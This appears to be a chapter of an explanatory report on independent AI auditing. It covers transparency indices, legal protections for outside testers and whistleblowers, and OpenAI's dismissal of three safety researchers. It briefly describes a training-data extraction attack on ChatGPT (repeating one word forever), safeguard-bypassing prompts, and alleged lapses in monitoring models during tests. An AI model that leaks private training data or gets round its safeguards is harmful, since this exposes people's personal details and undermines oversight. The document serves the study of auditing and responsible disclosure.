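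The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The last two scores aren't directly comparable, because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, some of the others became stricter, and the companies changed. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition submitted reports, compared with seven of 13 in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

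The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is meant to measure how good a company's safety practices are, not only how much it publishes. A panel of outside experts reads public documents and companies' survey answers, then grades areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for controlling much more capable systems. The table compares the overall grades from the December 2025 edition with the transparency scores.

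| Company | Transparency score, 2024 | Transparency score, 2025 | Safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | C |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | D |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | C+ |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | D |

OpenAI was less transparent than Amazon and Google but shared the best safety grade. It earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model. Both results can be right, because a company can keep its training data secret and still test its models seriously. But the safety grades depend more on the graders' opinions than the transparency scores do, and the institute that publishes the grades campaigns for stricter limits on AI.

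Neither index can show that a company's statements are true. If a system card described a test that never took place, the scorers would have no internal records to check it against. IBM's transparency score of 95, the highest in the index's history, therefore doesn't show that its models are the safest. An index is better at showing what companies leave out. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and Google, Meta and xAI did not say whom they had hired to evaluate risks. An auditor could start by asking for the overlap data and the evaluators' identities.

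### Testing products without permission

A researcher with an ordinary account can check some of a company's claims directly, but doing so may break the terms of service. In the winter of 2023–24, the artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him, and it threatened in its terms to pursue users whose copyright infringement cost it money. OpenAI, defending itself in a copyright lawsuit, accused The New York Times of paying someone to hack OpenAI's products to obtain evidence.

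*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked developers to promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules such as protecting users' privacy and reporting weaknesses responsibly. It also asked them to promise not to close testers' accounts for such research. Since a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, the proposal suggested that universities or other independent bodies vet testers in advance, or that companies justify suspensions and hear appeals. Without such safeguards, a company would decide for itself whether research that might embarrass it was done in good faith.

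In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a legal exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. It reasoned that the main obstacles to this research came from AI companies' control of their platforms, not from the part of copyright law it was reviewing. Researchers therefore still depend heavily on companies' promises.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by the same lead author and a larger group, addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. In 2023, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print text from its training data, including personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. No general procedure existed for reporting such flaws, and other companies' models may share them. The paper therefore proposes that researchers use a standard form that identifies the system and explains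 how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept reports about any kind of flaw, with legal protection for the people who send them. A coordination centre would pass reports on to every company whose products might be affected.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its existing legal protections to research on model safety. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice have made similar promises to independent evaluators. Results for the wider industry in the 2025 transparency index are less encouraging. Seven of its questions cover monitoring after release, including one about a company's policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. IBM earned all seven points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none.

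A company can also welcome reports of some flaws and exclude others. The bug bounty that OpenAI described to Stanford CRFM paid $200 to $20,000 for security faults, such as those that expose customers' data. It excluded "model safety" problems, such as prompts that get around a model's safeguards, though safety researchers often look for these.

Even an outside researcher with every protection sees only the released product. Testing ChatGPT could not have revealed most of what OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face breach. The developer's employees are the most likely to know about such things.

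### What staff may disclose

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees banned them for life from criticising the company and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares that were probably worth millions of dollars. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released most former employees from the ban.

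OpenAI had also recently dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. But according to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that he had sent the board a memo about poor security, and that OpenAI explicitly told him it would not have dismissed him without the memo.

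In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

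In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic said it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month. Such policies give employees a way to raise concerns inside the company, but the company still writes the rules and can decide that an employee has broken them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers from punishing a protected employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

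However, the act protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act does not list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients of these reports.

The hypothetical engineer discussed earlier told an Apollo assessor about a broken monitoring system, but Apollo might be unable to publish anything she said. If OpenAI's published framework promised such monitoring, she could instead tell California's attorney general that the company had not kept that promise. The attorney general could investigate without OpenAI's consent. But unless the investigation led to a lawsuit or another public statement, the public might learn of her report only through an anonymized yearly summary.

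European law goes further in some respects. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors' staff as well as employees. It also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent or if the authorities fail to act in time. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through a secure online tool since November 2025. These protections may not help much in San Francisco, where an employer could dismiss someone under American law.

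### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They were Tomek Korbak, the contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had worked on that investigation inside the company; and Jasmine Wang, who had co-led work on safety cases.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, traces the dispute to a September 1 news story. The story claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began investigating the leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Its security staff found disappearing messages in some of their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the breach. Greenblatt denies leaking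 confidential information to the publication, and the researchers deny ever sharing any outside the company.

The two sides' accounts differ on almost every important point:

| Subject | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for dismissal | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled |
| Contact with outsiders | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. Signal wasn't an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason | Korbak's job was to talk to METR. Balesni had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
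| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason. She had asked it to remove the access, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |
| Safety advocacy | It played no part | Korbak believes it was the real reason |

In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni similarly said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a public response reproduced by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI mentioned a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined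 in the letter they published" but did not describe it.

The public record shows that OpenAI investigated a leak, examined the researchers' contacts with an outside investigator and then dismissed the researchers. We don't know from it which information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, whether any of it left the company, or whether their criticism influenced the decision. OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep personnel records private, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. A breach of the rules and the researchers' criticism could both have contributed to the dismissals, since a company may punish a real breach more harshly when it comes from a critic.

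Messages to Greenblatt would not count as protected reports under SB 53, because the act does not list outside investigators as recipients. The researchers' warnings to senior colleagues might count, but only if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe that they were reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking to auditors. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its policies during the breach investigation. They ask it to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz calls such rules a key early test of whether OpenAI wants this contact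 to continue.

Anthropic, by comparison, announced in October that it would give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It told its own employees to share information with METR's staff, except for listed categories such as the designs of its models, so even employees who may dislike the exceptions know what they are.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit outside auditors' access. OpenAI has not ended that work, since ITPro lists METR among the four evaluators that OpenAI announced in November. The fear about access looks better founded, given the approved contacts and company attestations in Apollo's terms.

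### Leads for an invited auditor

Employees can also explain why an audit left something out. The outside report on the Hugging Face breach listed the questions its investigators could not examine, but it did not describe the arguments inside OpenAI about how much access to give them. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while OpenAI said its vice president for research and safety wanted to protect intellectual property. Readers still can't tell whether the restrictions were necessary, but they know that someone close to the work objected at the time.

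Staff may contradict a company's account by revealing what it omitted. Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman on October 29 about the dismissals and OpenAI's security. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claim that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives allegedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its August 31 reply to an earlier letter from one of them.

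This claim should carry limited weight for now, because the lawmakers took it from The New York Times and OpenAI's internal messages are not public. The lawmakers asked OpenAI for answers by November 13, and it doesn't appear to have published any. An auditor with access could check the claim without relying on anyone's memory. There should be messages or meeting notes about the warnings, and monitoring records should show which tests the company was watching that spring. METR and Redwood could not have investigated the claim, because it fell outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

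Public testing can also help auditors choose what to examine. If a researcher finds a simple prompt that gets past a public model's safeguards every time, the high refusal rate in the model's system card might still be accurate, because the company's test may not have included that kind of prompt. An auditor could repeat the original test with the researcher's prompt added.
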